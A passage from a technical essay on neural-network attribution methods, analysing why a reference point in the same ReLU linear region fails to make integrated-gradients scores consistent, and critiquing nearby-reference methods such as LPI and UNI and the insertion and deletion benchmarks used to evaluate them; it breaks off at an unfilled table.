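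Choosing a reference in the same linear region stops other regions from affecting the scores and preserves completeness. But the displacement from the reference still varies from input to input, so the scores also vary, and their order can reverse.

### What the scores become

If the path from x′ to x stays inside a region with weights w and constant b, feature k's score is

w_k · (x_k − x′_k),

whatever route the path takes. The constant b cancels in f(x) − f(x′), so the scores have the right sum, and the half of Proposition 2 that concerns completeness is right. The other half fails because x_k is still in the formula.

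The running example f has gradient (3, 1) wherever x1 − x2 exceeds 0.5. The inputs (1.5, 0.9) and (2, 1) and the references (1, 0) and (1.4, 0.2) all lie in that half-plane.

| Reference | Scores at (1.5, 0.9) | Scores at (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), in the other region | (2.0, 2.4) | (4, 2) |
| (1, 0) | (1.5, 0.9) | (3, 1) |
| (1.4, 0.2) | (0.3, 0.7) | (1.8, 0.8) |
| Average over (1, 0) and (1.4, 0.2) | (0.9, 0.8) | (2.4, 0.9) |

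With (1, 0) as the reference, x1 ranks first at both inputs, although the scores differ. With (1.4, 0.2), x2 ranks first at (1.5, 0.9) and x1 ranks first at the other input. IG produces the same reversal from (0, 0), but here no path crosses a crease. The input (1.5, 0.9) is 0.7 above the reference in x2 and only 0.1 above it in x1, so x2 scores higher even though x1's weight is three times as large.

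Averaging the scores over references in the region doesn't help, because it gives the same result as using the mean of those references, which is (1.2, 0.1) in the last row.

Making the region smaller doesn't help either. From any reference inside a region, changing x2 alone gives other inputs in the region, and at those inputs x2 gets all the credit. With the reference (1.4, 0.2), for example, the input (1.4, 0.8) has scores of (0, 0.6), though the output there is three times as sensitive to x1 as to x2. If every direction from the reference were equally likely, x2 would outrank x1 in about 20% of cases, however close the input was to the reference.

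### Where the published arguments go wrong

The proof of Lemma 1 drops the difference between the input and the reference on the grounds that it "can be omitted" when both lie in the same region. This leaves the gradient, which satisfies weak dependence. But lying in the same region makes only the gradients at the two points equal. The points themselves can still differ, and their difference is a factor in every score.

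Yang and colleagues illustrate the lemma with the discontinuous function of Srinivas and Fleuret, which equals 3·x1 + x2 when both features exceed 1. With a reference in that region, they give the scores as ε(3, 1) at both (1.5, 1.5) and (4, 4), where ε is a scaling factor. If the reference is fixed, ε must differ between the two inputs. With a reference of (1.2, 1.2), it is 0.3 at the first input and 2.8 at the second, so the scores are (0.9, 0.3) and (8.4, 2.8). The ratio of 3 to 1 also holds only if both features differ from the reference by the same amount. With a reference of (1.4, 1.1), which is in the same region, the scores are (0.3, 0.4) and (7.8, 2.9), so the counter-intuitive reversal returns, with x2 scoring higher than x1 at the first input.

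Akhtar and Jalwana use a similar function, with 4·x1 + x2 + 2 as its upper piece. They say a reference in the upper region always gives x1 four times the score of x2. The reference (3, 2) is a counterexample. At (4, 4) the displacement from it is (1, 2), so the scores are (4, 2), a ratio of 2. At (1.5, 1.5) the displacement is (−1.5, −0.5), so the scores are (−6, −0.5), a ratio of 12.

A version of Proposition 2 holds for the plain gradient. When the input and the reference lie in the same linear region, one of Srinivas and Fleuret's two exceptions, the gradient satisfies both weak dependence and completeness in the broad sense. But ordinary completeness with a fixed reference still rules out constant scores wherever the model's gradient is nonzero.

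### When the scores really are constant

A reference that moves with the input can avoid that conflict. Inside one region, feature k's score is w_k times its displacement from the reference. So a path that stays in the region gives constant scores exactly when each non-zero-weight feature's displacement is the same at every input. The full definition of weak dependence also requires that displacement to depend only on the region's w and b.

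This is possible for the running function. If the reference is always 1 lower than the input in both features, then (2, 1) has the reference (1, 0) and (1.5, 0.9) has (0.5, −0.1). Both references lie in the region with gradient (3, 1), and both inputs get scores of (3, 1). Completeness also holds, since each output exceeds its reference output by 4, the sum of the scores. The rule also works in the other region, where it always gives (1, 3), because the displacement is parallel to the crease and so keeps each reference on the same side as its input.

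So weak dependence and ordinary completeness can coexist if the reference moves. One problem with this as a general remedy is that constant scores need not be sensible. A fixed displacement of (1, 4) also keeps every reference in the region with gradient (3, 1), but it gives scores of (3, 4) at every input there, which ranks the less influential feature first. The scores are proportional to the weights only if the displacement is the same in every feature.

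The more serious problem is that the rule needs a region that goes on forever. Suppose a region is bounded, and suppose that for every input x in it the reference x − d is also in it, where d is fixed and not zero. The point x − d is itself an input in the region, so its own reference, x − 2d, must be in the region too. By the same reasoning so must x − 3d, x − 4d and so on. These points get arbitrarily far from x, which is impossible in a bounded region. Hence d must be zero, and then every score is zero. (If some weights are zero, the same argument applies to the remaining features.)

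Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so every region of valid images is bounded. This means no fixed displacement can work for every image in a region unless references may have pixel values outside that range.

The displacement can still shrink near the region's boundary while staying equal across features. If x′ = x − ε(x)·(1, …, 1), with ε(x) small enough to keep x′ inside the region, the scores are ε(x)·w. This is the most generous reading of the example in *Local Path Integration for Attribution*. The scores are now complete and rank features consistently within the region, but their size and the output difference they add up to both depend on the chosen distance to the reference. Dividing by ε(x) removes this last dependence and leaves w, the plain gradient. The integral is then unnecessary, since a single gradient calculation at x gives the same numbers, and the scores no longer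 satisfy ordinary completeness.

With a reference in the same region, a user can at least recover the true local slope by dividing each score by the displacement, provided the displacement is known and isn't zero. This is consistent with Bilodeau and colleagues' result that complete and linear scores can be useless for judging local behaviour, because that result applies only when the reference is not too close to the input.

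### A straight line can leave the region

So far the path has stayed inside the region. IG's path can leave it even when both endpoints are inside, because a linear region need not be convex. For example, the function −min(x2, max(0, x1)) has the same non-convex region as the network of Stargalla and colleagues. The reference (−3, −1) and the input (3, 2) both lie in that region, where the weights are (0, −1).

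If the path stayed in the region, the scores would be (0, −3). The straight line instead crosses a flat area and then a wedge where the function equals −x1. IG therefore gives (−1, −2), so x1 receives a third of the credit even though the output does not depend on x1 near either endpoint. Completeness still holds because the scores sum to −3 and the output falls from 1 to −2.

A bent path solves the problem here. Raising x1 to 3 and then x2 to 2 keeps the path in the region and gives (0, −3). A user who keeps the straight line can require the input and the reference to switch on the same ReLU units, since inputs that share an on/off pattern form a convex set. This convexity depends on the activation function. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, note that regions are in general not convex for ReLU6, a variant that stops rising once its output reaches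 6.

### Saturation returns

Integrated gradients and similar methods introduced reference points largely to deal with saturation, and a reference in the same linear region as the input removes that benefit. In the saturation example, 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, moving the reference from 0 to 1.5 brings the score back to 0. The same happens in any flat region, because all the weights there are zero and so the score is zero for any displacement.

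Yang and colleagues argue that references near the input can still handle saturated features. They say that a feature can be absent to different degrees, and that greater absence requires pixel values "considerably different" from those of the input. They expect a large enough set of nearby images to include such values. In a flat region, though, the size of the difference doesn't affect the score. For the input 2 in the example, references of 1.1, 5 and 1,000 all give a score of 0. Only references below 1 give the feature any credit, and they lie in another region.

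The two hoped-for benefits therefore conflict. The path can recover the credit for a saturated feature only if it reaches points where the output was still rising. The scores then include gradients from outside the input's region, the original cause of the problem with weak dependence.

### How large are the regions of trained networks?

A same-region reference would be more useful if regions were large enough to hold a meaningfully different input. The distance from an input to the edge of its region is easy to calculate for a ReLU network. Write z(x) for the weighted sum that enters a unit and b_z for the threshold at which the unit switches on. The distance to the nearest boundary is the smallest value, over all units, of

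|z(x) − b_z| / ‖∇z(x)‖.

The numerator is how far the unit is from switching, and the denominator is how fast its sum can change as the input moves. In the running function, the only unit has z = x1 − x2 and a threshold of 0.5, and its gradient has length √2. The input (2, 1) is therefore about 0.35 from the crease, and (1.5, 0.9) is about 0.07 from it.

Hanin and Rolnick prove that in randomly initialised networks this distance is on average at least a constant divided by the number of units. They also trained fully connected networks on MNIST and measured the distance at 10,000 random points with the same average and spread as the data. Throughout training it stayed between roughly 0.4 and 1.5 divided by the number of units, and real training and test images gave similar results. A network with three layers of 64 units has 192 units, so the typical distance is between 0.002 and 0.008. If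 pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is the same as changing a single pixel by 0.5 to 2 grey levels out of 255.

This is the distance in the worst direction, and regions can extend much further in others. Hanin and Rolnick also counted regions along lines through the origin and a training image, the lines IG follows from an all-zero reference. Each full line crossed about as many regions as the network had units. That is far fewer than the exponential number possible in theory, but an IG path can still average over many different gradients.

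Region size also varies within a network and between networks:

- The distances that Hanin and Rolnick measured in a small network ranged over many orders of magnitude.
- *Computing Linear Regions in Neural Networks with Skip Connections* (2025) plots every region of several small networks with two inputs. When the training function was one likely to cause overfitting, clusters of tiny regions appeared near the centre.
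- In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks*, which compares four ways of training on two-dimensional data, the ordinary classifier had the most regions and the most elongated ones. A model trained by self-distillation, which uses no labels, had the largest regions on average.

During training, the distance to the nearest boundary in the MNIST networks first rose quickly and then fell more slowly. *Bounding The Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks* (2020) reports the same rise and fall. Hanin and Rolnick speculate that regions expand while a network learns general patterns and contract when it starts fitting individual examples.

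### Measurements on modern image models

These networks are tiny by current standards. In *How Local Is Local Enough?*, Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues (2026) tested seven widely used image encoders, which turn an image into a list of numbers called an embedding. They changed 1,000 ImageNet photographs by increasing amounts and compared the actual change in the embedding with the change the gradient predicts. For each photograph, they recorded the point at which the prediction was off by more than 10% in size or direction.

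These amounts are in grey levels, where one grey level is a root-mean-square change of one step on the 0 to 255 scale. Along random directions, the median photograph reached the 10% error at 0.05 to 0.31 grey levels, depending on the encoder. For each encoder, at least 94% of photographs reached it before one grey level. The table compares the result for ResNet-50, a standard ReLU network, with some familiar changes.

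| Change to the photograph | Size in grey levels |
|---|---|
| 10% error in ResNet-50, most sensitive direction | about 0.007 or less |
| 10% error in ResNet-50, random directions | 0.15 |
| Rounding error of an ordinary 8-bit image | 0.29 |
| One of 50 steps of IG from a black image | 2.60 |
| The whole IG path from a black image | 130 |

In a ReLU network, the linear prediction is exact until the change crosses a region boundary. For the median photograph, a change of 0.15 grey levels therefore leaves the region in at least some of the random directions. The region may end much sooner, because the gradient often changes little between neighbouring regions and the prediction can stay nearly right across several boundaries. One IG step is about 17 times as long as the distance at which the prediction fails.

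These numbers are discouraging for anyone looking for a reference image. An ordinary 8-bit image that stays within 0.15 grey levels of the photograph must match it exactly in about 98% of its pixel values, even if the rest differ by only one level, and every matching value gets a score of zero. Another photograph from the training set would typically be tens of grey levels away.

A reference with a different predicted label is also usually too far away. Szymkowiak and colleagues tested DeepFool, a method that searches for the smallest change that alters a classifier's label. Its first step goes slightly past the point where the gradient predicts that the label will change. Across four classifiers, in 77% to 90% of photographs, this step was longer than the distance at which the linear prediction fails. It changed the label in only 8.5% to 39.4% of photographs. So in most cases, no reference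 in the same region can be used to explain why the classifier chose this class over the nearest alternative.

Training a network to withstand deliberate tampering with its inputs can lengthen these distances, but not by enough to matter here. With such training, the median rose from 0.23 grey levels to at most 0.46 for ResNet-50, and from 0.23 to 0.77 for a vision transformer.

The gradient is still useful outside the linear region. In another test, Szymkowiak and colleagues moved each image by 0.357 grey levels in a direction meant to raise the classifier's confidence in its top class. The median change in the confidence score was only 31% to 64% of what the gradient predicted, depending on the classifier and the images. But the change had the predicted sign at least 97.8% of the time.

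### Networks without linear regions

Many current models, including most transformers, replace the ReLU with a smooth function such as GELU, which looks like a ReLU with a rounded corner. For these models, "the same linear region" has no literal meaning, because a function built entirely from operations like GELU can't be exactly linear in even a tiny ball unless it is linear everywhere. Without such regions, the definition of weak dependence rules out no attribution map, and no reference can share the input's region.

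Replacing ReLU(z) in the running function with the smooth approximation 0.1·ln(1 + e^(10z)) shows the effect. The gradient at (2, 1) hardly changes, from (3, 1) to (2.99, 1.01). At (1.5, 0.9), which is closer to the old crease, it changes from (3, 1) to (2.46, 1.54). The two inputs no longer have the same weights, and moving either one slightly changes its weights again.

Srinivas and Fleuret extend their own method to smooth activations by replacing each one with its tangent line at the current input. The tangent's slope goes into the gradient, and its intercept counts as an implicit bias. This recovers the output exactly at each input, so it preserves completeness. But every input now has its own tangent. In the smoothed example, the intercept is about 0.004 at (2, 1) and 0.058 at (1.5, 0.9). Because the weights and constants both vary continuously, two nearby inputs need not have the same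 explanation.

A looser version of the same-region condition carries over. Suppose the slope for feature k stays within δ of its value at x along the line from x′ to x. Then the average slope is also within δ of that value, so the IG score is within δ·|x_k − x′_k| of the local slope times the displacement. A user can require a small δ in place of the δ = 0 that holds within a linear region of a ReLU network. The score still depends on the displacement, so even a very small δ doesn't make the scores constant.

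Smooth activations don't appear to provide more room for a reference either. Among the encoders that Szymkowiak and colleagues measured, ConvNeXt-T and the transformer ViT-S/16 both use GELU. Their linear predictions reached 10% error at distances of 0.12 and 0.16 grey levels, almost the same as ResNet-50's 0.15. The two smooth networks had much larger near-linear neighbourhoods only before training, when the distances were 13.2 and 6.9 grey levels, against 0.26 for ResNet-50.

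## How do proposed methods choose a nearby reference, and do they work?

A linear region of a modern image classifier is too small to contain an image that looks different from the input, so methods that choose a nearby reference use a proxy for the region. Some look for images with similar outputs, and others stay within a very short distance of the input. These methods usually score better than IG from a black image on insertion and deletion tests. But images with similar outputs may lie in different regions, and the tests don't measure whether explanations agree within a region.

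### Grouping training images by their logits

*Local Path Integration for Attribution* replaces the linear region with a group of training images that produce similar logits. Its method, local path integration (LPI), prepares these groups once for each network:

1. Run every training image through the network and record its logits.
2. Sort the logits into a few groups with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest group centre. The experiments used 9 groups for the classifier VGG-16 and 7 for ResNet-34.
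3. Divide each group into smaller clusters and keep the image nearest each cluster's centre as its representative, with a weight that reflects the cluster's size.

To explain an input, LPI finds the group that matches its logits and draws 20 references from that group's representatives. It then follows the same sampling procedure as expected gradients, with one random point per reference. (The printed formula weights each reference by its probability even though the sampling already does so, which would count the probability twice.)

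The table gives averages over 50,000 ImageNet photographs. Higher insertion scores and lower deletion scores are better. The reference in adversarial gradient integration (AGI) is a slightly altered copy of the input that the network misclassifies.

| Method | VGG-16 insertion | VGG-16 deletion | VGG-16 difference | ResNet-34 insertion | ResNet-34 deletion | ResNet-34 difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
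| Random scores | 0.227 | 0.227 | 0.000 | 0.355 | 0.356 | −0.001 |
| Plain gradient | 0.418 | 0.204 | 0.214 | 0.487 | 0.175 | 0.312 |
| IG | 0.425 | 0.222 | 0.203 | 0.489 | 0.425 | 0.064 |
| Expected gradients | 0.443 | 0.180 | 0.263 | 0.526 | 0.259 | 0.267 |
| AGI | 0.484 | 0.184 | 0.300 | 0.531 | 0.278 | 0.253 |
| LPI | 0.487 | 0.175 | 0.312 | 0.547 | 0.257 | 0.290 |

LPI has the best insertion results, and the best deletion result on VGG-16. But on ResNet-34, the plain gradient scores 0.175 on deletion, much better than LPI's 0.257, and it also has a better difference between insertion and deletion. So the paper's claim that LPI consistently outperforms all related methods is too strong. The plain gradient also satisfies weak dependence, and needs only one gradient calculation and no reference. IG's deletion result on ResNet-34 is worse than that of random scores, but it may be a copying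 error, because it is identical to IG's insertion result on VGG-16.

The difference columns correspond to DiffID, a test that the same paper introduced. At each step, DiffID compares an image that keeps only the highest-scoring pixels with one that keeps the same share of the lowest-scoring pixels. (The paper describes the deletion test as removing the lowest-scoring pixels, but that would make the two images identical and the result always zero.) A mean value replaces the missing pixels, because black patches create sharp artificial edges.

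LPI's groups are far too broad to be linear regions. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, so each of the 7 groups for ResNet-34 holds about 180,000 images on average. Given the distances that Szymkowiak and colleagues measured, almost none of these images could share a linear region with the input. The LPI paper also reports fairly stable results when the number of groups changes, which would be surprising if the groups matched linear regions.

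LPI may still choose useful references. On ResNet-34, it did better with 5 references than expected gradients did with 20, perhaps because a group of images with similar outputs offers more relevant comparisons than the whole training set. That would be a good reason to use LPI, but it is unrelated to weak dependence.

### Matching the input's logits

Akhtar and Jalwana construct a reference for each input instead of choosing one from the training data. They start from a blurred copy of the input and adjust it until its logits match the input's, while keeping every pixel at least δ away from its value in the input. This minimum distance prevents the blind spot for pixels that match the reference. They also filter the gradients along the path, because the model's confidence can peak partway along an ordinary path instead of rising steadily towards the input.

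Akhtar and Jalwana report consistent gains over existing methods on several datasets, models and measures. The gains may not come from matching the logits, because their method also starts from a blurred copy and filters the gradients. Kim and colleagues tested a method that starts from a blurred copy and gradually sharpens it, without matching logits. On ResNet-18 with ImageNet photographs, it scored 0.312 on DiffID, compared with 0.159 for IG from a black image, but it changes the path as well as the reference. The most informative control for logit matching would be IG from Akhtar and Jalwana's blurred copy before any adjustment.

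The running function shows how little a matching output guarantees. Its output at (2, 1) is 6. Suppose δ is 0.3, so that both features of the reference must differ from the input by at least that much. Two references that qualify are:

- (2.3, 0.1), which is in the same region as the input and gives scores of (−0.9, 0.9);
- (0, 2), which is in the other region and gives scores of (2.67, −2.67).

Both references have an output of 6, yet they produce opposite feature rankings. The same-region reference even gives the less influential feature the higher score. Inputs in the same region can also have dissimilar outputs. For example, (10, 1) shares its weights with (2, 1) but has an output of 30.

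A typical ImageNet classifier has 1,000 logits to match, but a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values. Even an exact match on every logit therefore leaves a huge set of possible images, which can lie in many different regions of input space.

Logit matching also conflicts with the purpose of completeness. If the outputs at the input and the reference are equal, complete scores must sum to zero, so the positive and negative scores cancel. Such a map can explain why two different images receive the same output, but not why that output is high, which is what most users of a classifier want to know. Filtering the gradients may change the sum, but then the scores no longer account for the difference in outputs.

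### Finding a reference by unlearning

Choi, Duplessis and Belongie (2024), in *Unlearning-based Neural Interpretations*, look for a reference that is close to the input but has a lower output. They call the method UNI:

1. Move the network's weights one step in the direction that most increases its error on the input. This produces a weakened copy of the network that is less confident about the image.
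2. Search for a slightly altered image to which the original network responds as the weakened copy responds to the unaltered one. The search takes ten steps, each of which reduces the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. After each step, the method rescales the alteration to a length of ε = 0.25.
3. Apply IG from the altered image to the input, using the original network and 15 points along the line.

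The resulting reference looks almost the same as the input. The average LPIPS distance, a measure of visual difference that is 0 for identical images, was at most 0.025. But the network's confidence in its prediction fell by 70% to 95%, depending on the architecture.

Choi and colleagues call this reference "featureless" and write that it can erase the features the model relies on. But if the image looks unchanged and the model's confidence has mostly disappeared, the reference seems closer to an adversarial example than a featureless image. Sundararajan and colleagues used an altered photograph of a microscope to warn against this kind of reference.

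Choi and colleagues also argue that matching the weakened network's outputs encourages the reference to use the same piecewise-linear weights as the input. The argument has the same gap as logit matching, because the search compares only outputs and does not check which ReLU units are on. These outputs also come from networks with different weights.

UNI's short distance makes it more likely to stay in the region, but its chances are probably still not good. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels with values from 0 to 1, a length of 0.25 is about 0.16 grey levels. If the length applies after the usual rescaling of ImageNet inputs, it is closer to 0.04. Either distance would be short in a random direction. But UNI searches for a change that sharply lowers the model's confidence, and Szymkowiak and colleagues found that ResNet-50's linear predictions failed within about 0.007 grey levels in the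 most sensitive direction.

UNI explains a class probability rather than a logit, which adds a further complication because converting logits to probabilities makes the output nonlinear even inside a linear region. If the running function were the logit of a two-class model, the gradient of the logit would be (3, 1) at both (1.5, 0.9) and (2, 1), but the gradient of the probability would be almost five times as large at the first point as at the second.

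### When a short step does give consistent scores

A simplified version of UNI can work. Suppose the method explains a logit and reaches the reference by moving a fixed distance ε from the input, straight down the gradient. If the step stays in the region, feature k's displacement is ε·w_k/‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. Multiplying by the weight gives a score of

ε·w_k²/‖w‖.

These scores are complete, and they satisfy weak dependence because they depend only on the region's weights and the fixed ε. With ε = 0.1, both (1.5, 0.9) and (2, 1) get scores of about (0.28, 0.03) under the running function. The ratio is 9 to 1 instead of 3 to 1 because the gradient is now used twice, as the slope and to choose the displacement.

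The agreement fails once the step crosses the crease. With ε = 0.25, (2, 1) gets (0.71, 0.08), but (1.5, 0.9) gets (0.54, 0.14) because part of its path lies in the other region. For any ε, every bounded region with non-zero weights has inputs close enough to its edge for the step to cross it, so a fixed step can provide consistency only away from the edges.

Even when UNI works, integrating along its path adds little to the explanation. Choi and colleagues show that UNI's maps look similar with 1, 15 or 30 points. They present this stability as an advantage over IG, and it does save computation. But with one point, their formula takes the gradient at the input itself, so the map is just the plain gradient multiplied by the alteration.

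### What UNI's experiments show

The table compares UNI with IG from a black image on five classifiers. MuFidelity replaces random sets of pixels, 25% of the image at a time, and measures the correlation between the sum of their scores and the change in confidence. In the attack test, an adversary changes each pixel by up to 8 grey levels to disrupt the map without changing the predicted class. The last two columns show how many of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed the same after the attack.

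| Classifier | Insertion, UNI | Insertion, IG | MuFidelity, UNI | MuFidelity, IG | Overlap after attack, UNI | Overlap after attack, IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 37% | 20% |
| EfficientNetV2-S | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 39% | 17% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.63 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 35% | 15% |
| VGG-16 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 36% | 26% |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 41% | 17% |

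UNI's insertion results are the best in the comparison and much better than IG's. The MuFidelity results are less impressive. The highest is 0.18, from Guided IG on ConvNeXt-T, where it did slightly better than UNI. Choi and colleagues also report absolute values, so a map whose scores consistently had the wrong sign would do well too.

UNI's maps were more robust to attack, although they still lost about 60% of their top pixels. A sixth classifier, Swin-T, has results identical to ResNet-18's for every method in both attack tables, which looks like a copying error. The attack test can't show whether UNI satisfies weak dependence, because a change of 8 grey levels goes far beyond a typical linear region.

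Another experiment tested whether the model's confidence rises steadily from the reference to the input. The rank correlation between position along the path and confidence was 0.89 to 0.99 for UNI and 0.28 to 0.88 for IG. Any short path that starts at an image chosen for its low confidence should give roughly similar correlations to UNI's, so the result doesn't show that the features along the path go from absent to present.

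Choi and colleagues make a stronger case against fixed references. They altered ImageNet photographs in ways that resembled the usual references and inspected the maps:

- After changes in brightness or saturation, IG from a black image missed dark parts of objects, such as a boat's hull.
- IG from a blurred image failed to highlight meaningful features when the input was already blurred.
- IG from a noisy image gave scattered scores, even to neighbouring pixels of the same object, when the input contained noise.

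The blurred case follows from the formula, because blurring an already blurred image changes it very little, which leaves almost no displacement. These illustrations were selected and not scored, but they show that a reference can work on clean photographs and fail on ordinary corrupted ones. Choi and colleagues go too far in saying that UNI eliminates all external assumptions, because someone still has to choose the size of the unlearning step, the way to measure distance and ε.

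Choi and colleagues also tested UNI on three language models, comparing its scores with activation patching, which replaces one of the model's internal values and records the effect on the output. On 100 prompts, UNI's scores were about half as far from the patching results as those from a random reference (3.12 against 6.64 for Pythia-1B). However, moving the reference closer to the input shrinks both the scores and the patching results, and so the distance between them. Converting UNI's references back into words gave the original text, so these references didn't represent missing words in any ordinary sense.

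### Filtering the points on the path

*Re-calibrating Feature Attributions for Model Interpretation* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2023), from the group behind LPI, proposes a method that keeps existing references but discards part of the path. It is meant to address the way attribution maps often switch between positive and negative from one pixel to the next. People commonly take absolute values to make these maps readable, but this changes the order of the pixels, and the resulting scores no longer satisfy the axioms, which apply to the signed scores.

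To fix this, they imagine an ideal reference in the direction that lowers the model's output. At each point on the path, they multiply each feature's gradient by its remaining distance to the input. If the product is positive, they treat the point as valid for that feature and include the product in the average. Otherwise, they discard the product. The method never constructs the ideal reference and only uses the signs of these products to decide which points would be on the way to it.

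Recalibration therefore cannot produce negative scores. For the running example function, ordinary IG from (0, 1) to (1.5, 0.9) gives scores of (1.69, −0.29). Recalibration would discard every point for x2, because x2 falls slightly while its gradient is positive. The map would then not show that the change in x2 lowered the output, and the scores would no longer be complete.

The method also changes the weights along the path, because it multiplies each gradient by the remaining distance to the input. This distance shrinks from the full displacement at the reference to zero at the input. Yang and colleagues note that its average is half the full displacement, so they multiply by a constant factor of 2 to compensate. The weights still depend on position, since the gradient at position α gets a weight of 2(1 − α), which falls from 2 at the reference to 0 at the input.

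This moves the explanation away from the input's own region. With (0, 0) as the reference, the running function's attributions at (1.5, 0.9) are (1.58, 2.65), compared with (2.0, 2.4) under IG. At (2, 1) they are (3.0, 2.5). All the products are positive, so the filter discards nothing. The ranking still reverses between these two inputs, even though they are in the same region. Yang and colleagues also give a version that needs less computation, which keeps or discards each reference's whole IG score for a feature. In this example, that version only multiplies the IG scores by a common factor.

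Recalibration nevertheless raised the DiffID results of five existing methods on ResNet-34 and VGG-16. It also generally helped when the researchers retrained networks on images with pixels removed, and on Sensitivity-n, which checks whether the scores of a set of pixels add up to the effect of setting them to zero. They ran the Sensitivity-n test on 1,000 images, with 100 random sets of pixels at each size. These results suggest that discarding some gradients makes maps better at identifying useful pixels, even though it breaks one of the axioms that Yang and colleagues set out to respect.

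### The replacement value is also a reference

Insertion and deletion tests also require choosing a reference, because removed pixels must be replaced with something. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) compared more than 15 attribution methods on ResNet-50, using over 2,000 ImageNet photographs and 11 kinds of replacement, including zeros, blurring and noise. The ranking of methods on the deletion test changed greatly with the replacement.

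A linear model shows why, because removing a feature lowers the output by exactly its IG score when the replacement value is the reference. So if the test fills removed pixels with zeros, the best explanation is IG from an all-zero reference, or an equivalent method. If the test instead lowers every removed feature by the same amount, the best explanation ranks features by their weights alone, as the plain gradient does.

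For example, in the model 3·x1 + x2 at (1, 4), setting x1 to 0 lowers the output by 3 and setting x2 to 0 lowers it by 4, so a test that replaces features with zeros favours a map that ranks x2 first. Lowering x1 by 0.5 reduces the output by 1.5, while lowering x2 by 0.5 reduces it by only 0.5, so a test that uses this change favours a map that ranks x1 first. Both tests are right about the model, but the first measures the effect of removing a feature's whole value and the second measures the effect of changing each feature by the same amount.

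Picard and colleagues prove a similar result for uniform noise, but their statement appears to have a sign error. They add noise between 0 and 1 to the removed features and conclude that the plain gradient gives the best deletion result. Adding a positive amount to a feature with a positive weight raises the output, so removing the features with the largest weights first would give the worst result. The conclusion would hold if the noise were subtracted.

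The insertion test gave more stable rankings because its score came mostly from images unlike the network's training data. Picard and colleagues found that such images contributed about 80% of the score, using the distance from each altered image to the nearest training image in the network's internal features. This is worrying because the test therefore rewards maps that quickly turn a nearly empty image into something the network recognises, which may differ from finding the pixels that mattered in the original photograph.

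DiffID doesn't remove these problems. Subtracting the deletion result is meant to cancel much of the effect of unnatural images, but the effects cancel only if the two altered images distort the network's output equally. The network may respond very differently to an image made of scattered high-scoring pixels and one made of the remaining pixels. Picard and colleagues tested SRG, another score intended to reduce the influence of the replacement, and found that the rankings still depended partly on which replacement was used.

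Realistic replacements can fail too. Picard and colleagues describe a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. Removing the snow should lower the classifier's confidence, but an image generator would probably fill the gap with more snow. A nearby reference may also leave in place whatever the model relies on. Picard and colleagues instead propose a replacement image that brings the network's last internal features close to zero. This removes information while staying closer to the training data than standard replacements do, but a separate image must be made for each network.

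### Different tests, different winners

Evaluations of a nearby reference can produce very different results, as AGI shows. On ResNet-18 with ImageNet photographs, Choi and colleagues report an insertion result of 0.56 for AGI and 0.26 for IG. Kim and colleagues used the same architecture and dataset but found almost no difference, with 0.255 for AGI and 0.256 for IG. On photographs of flowers, AGI's DiffID result was only 0.014, compared with 0.177 for IG.

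The two studies differ in their software settings and test procedures, so their numbers aren't directly comparable. Still, a method's advantage over IG isn't settled if it more than doubles IG's result in one study and only equals it in another. Kim and colleagues compared ten methods in 2026 but left out LPI and UNI, so their results don't show whether the large gains reported for those two methods would hold under a different test.

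A more recent study addresses this problem with two tests that have opposite biases. In *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths*, Niwarthana, Tan and Rajapakse (2026) explain a model that predicts Parkinson's disease from brain scans and 1,654 genetic variants. Their path starts at a healthy person's genotype and passes through the genotypes of other real people to reach the patient's. They keep a distant reference but try to make each step short and realistic.

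The first test replaces high-ranking variants one at a time, which favours methods that score each variant separately. The second test does the same, then moves the altered genotype to the nearest real one, which favours the new method. Niwarthana and colleagues treat the first test as more important because it is biased against their method. Lower deletion results and higher insertion results are better.

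| Method | First test, deletion | First test, insertion | Second test, deletion | Second test, insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| SHAP with real genotypes | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.63 |
| Path through real genotypes | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.65 |

The new path beats IG on both tests, so that result holds whichever bias one accepts. It beats SHAP only on the second test, so using that test alone would have made it appear to be the best method.

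Niwarthana and colleagues also created artificial data in which they knew the 30 variants that caused the disease. With 2,000 people and interacting variants, their method scored 0.57 for finding these variants, against 0.31 for IG and about 0.02 for chance. When the variants acted independently, the two methods scored almost the same, at 0.62 and 0.61, as theory predicts. With interacting variants and only 200 people, about the size of the real study, the scores fell to 0.19 and 0.11. Both are better than chance but too low to identify individual variants with confidence.

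Changing the healthy person used as the reference still changed the explanation. For the top 100 variants, the variance in rank across five references was 68,400 for IG and 14,800 for the new method, or standard deviations of about 260 and 120 places in a list of 1,654.

### How to test consistency within a region

Weak dependence is part of the argument for both LPI and UNI, but neither evaluation compares maps for two inputs in the same linear region. The tests of recalibration and of the genotype paths don't either. Insertion and deletion tests can't make this comparison because they examine one input at a time. A method could pass them at every input even if the ranking in its maps changes within a region.

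A direct test is possible for any ReLU network:

1. Choose an input x and record which units are on. If the network also has max-pooling, which passes on the largest of several values, record which value wins each time.
2. Choose a random direction. Within the region, the sum entering each unit changes at a constant rate along that direction, so it is easy to calculate where the first unit would switch or the first max-pooling winner would change.
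3. Move 90% of the way to that point. Check that the new input y has the same on/off pattern and the same gradient of the logit as x.
4. Run the whole attribution method at both inputs, including its search for a reference, and compare the two maps.

In the running function, the crease is 0.5 to the left of (2, 1), so y would be (1.55, 1). Repeating the procedure from y in a new direction reaches more distant parts of the region. The comparison should include both the size of the scores and the order of the features, since a method might preserve only one.

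The table shows the results the test would give at the usual two inputs, which are in the same region. The rows for nearby references use simplified rules instead of the full published algorithms.

| Method | Scores at (1.5, 0.9) | Scores at (2, 1) | Same map? |
|---|---|---|---|
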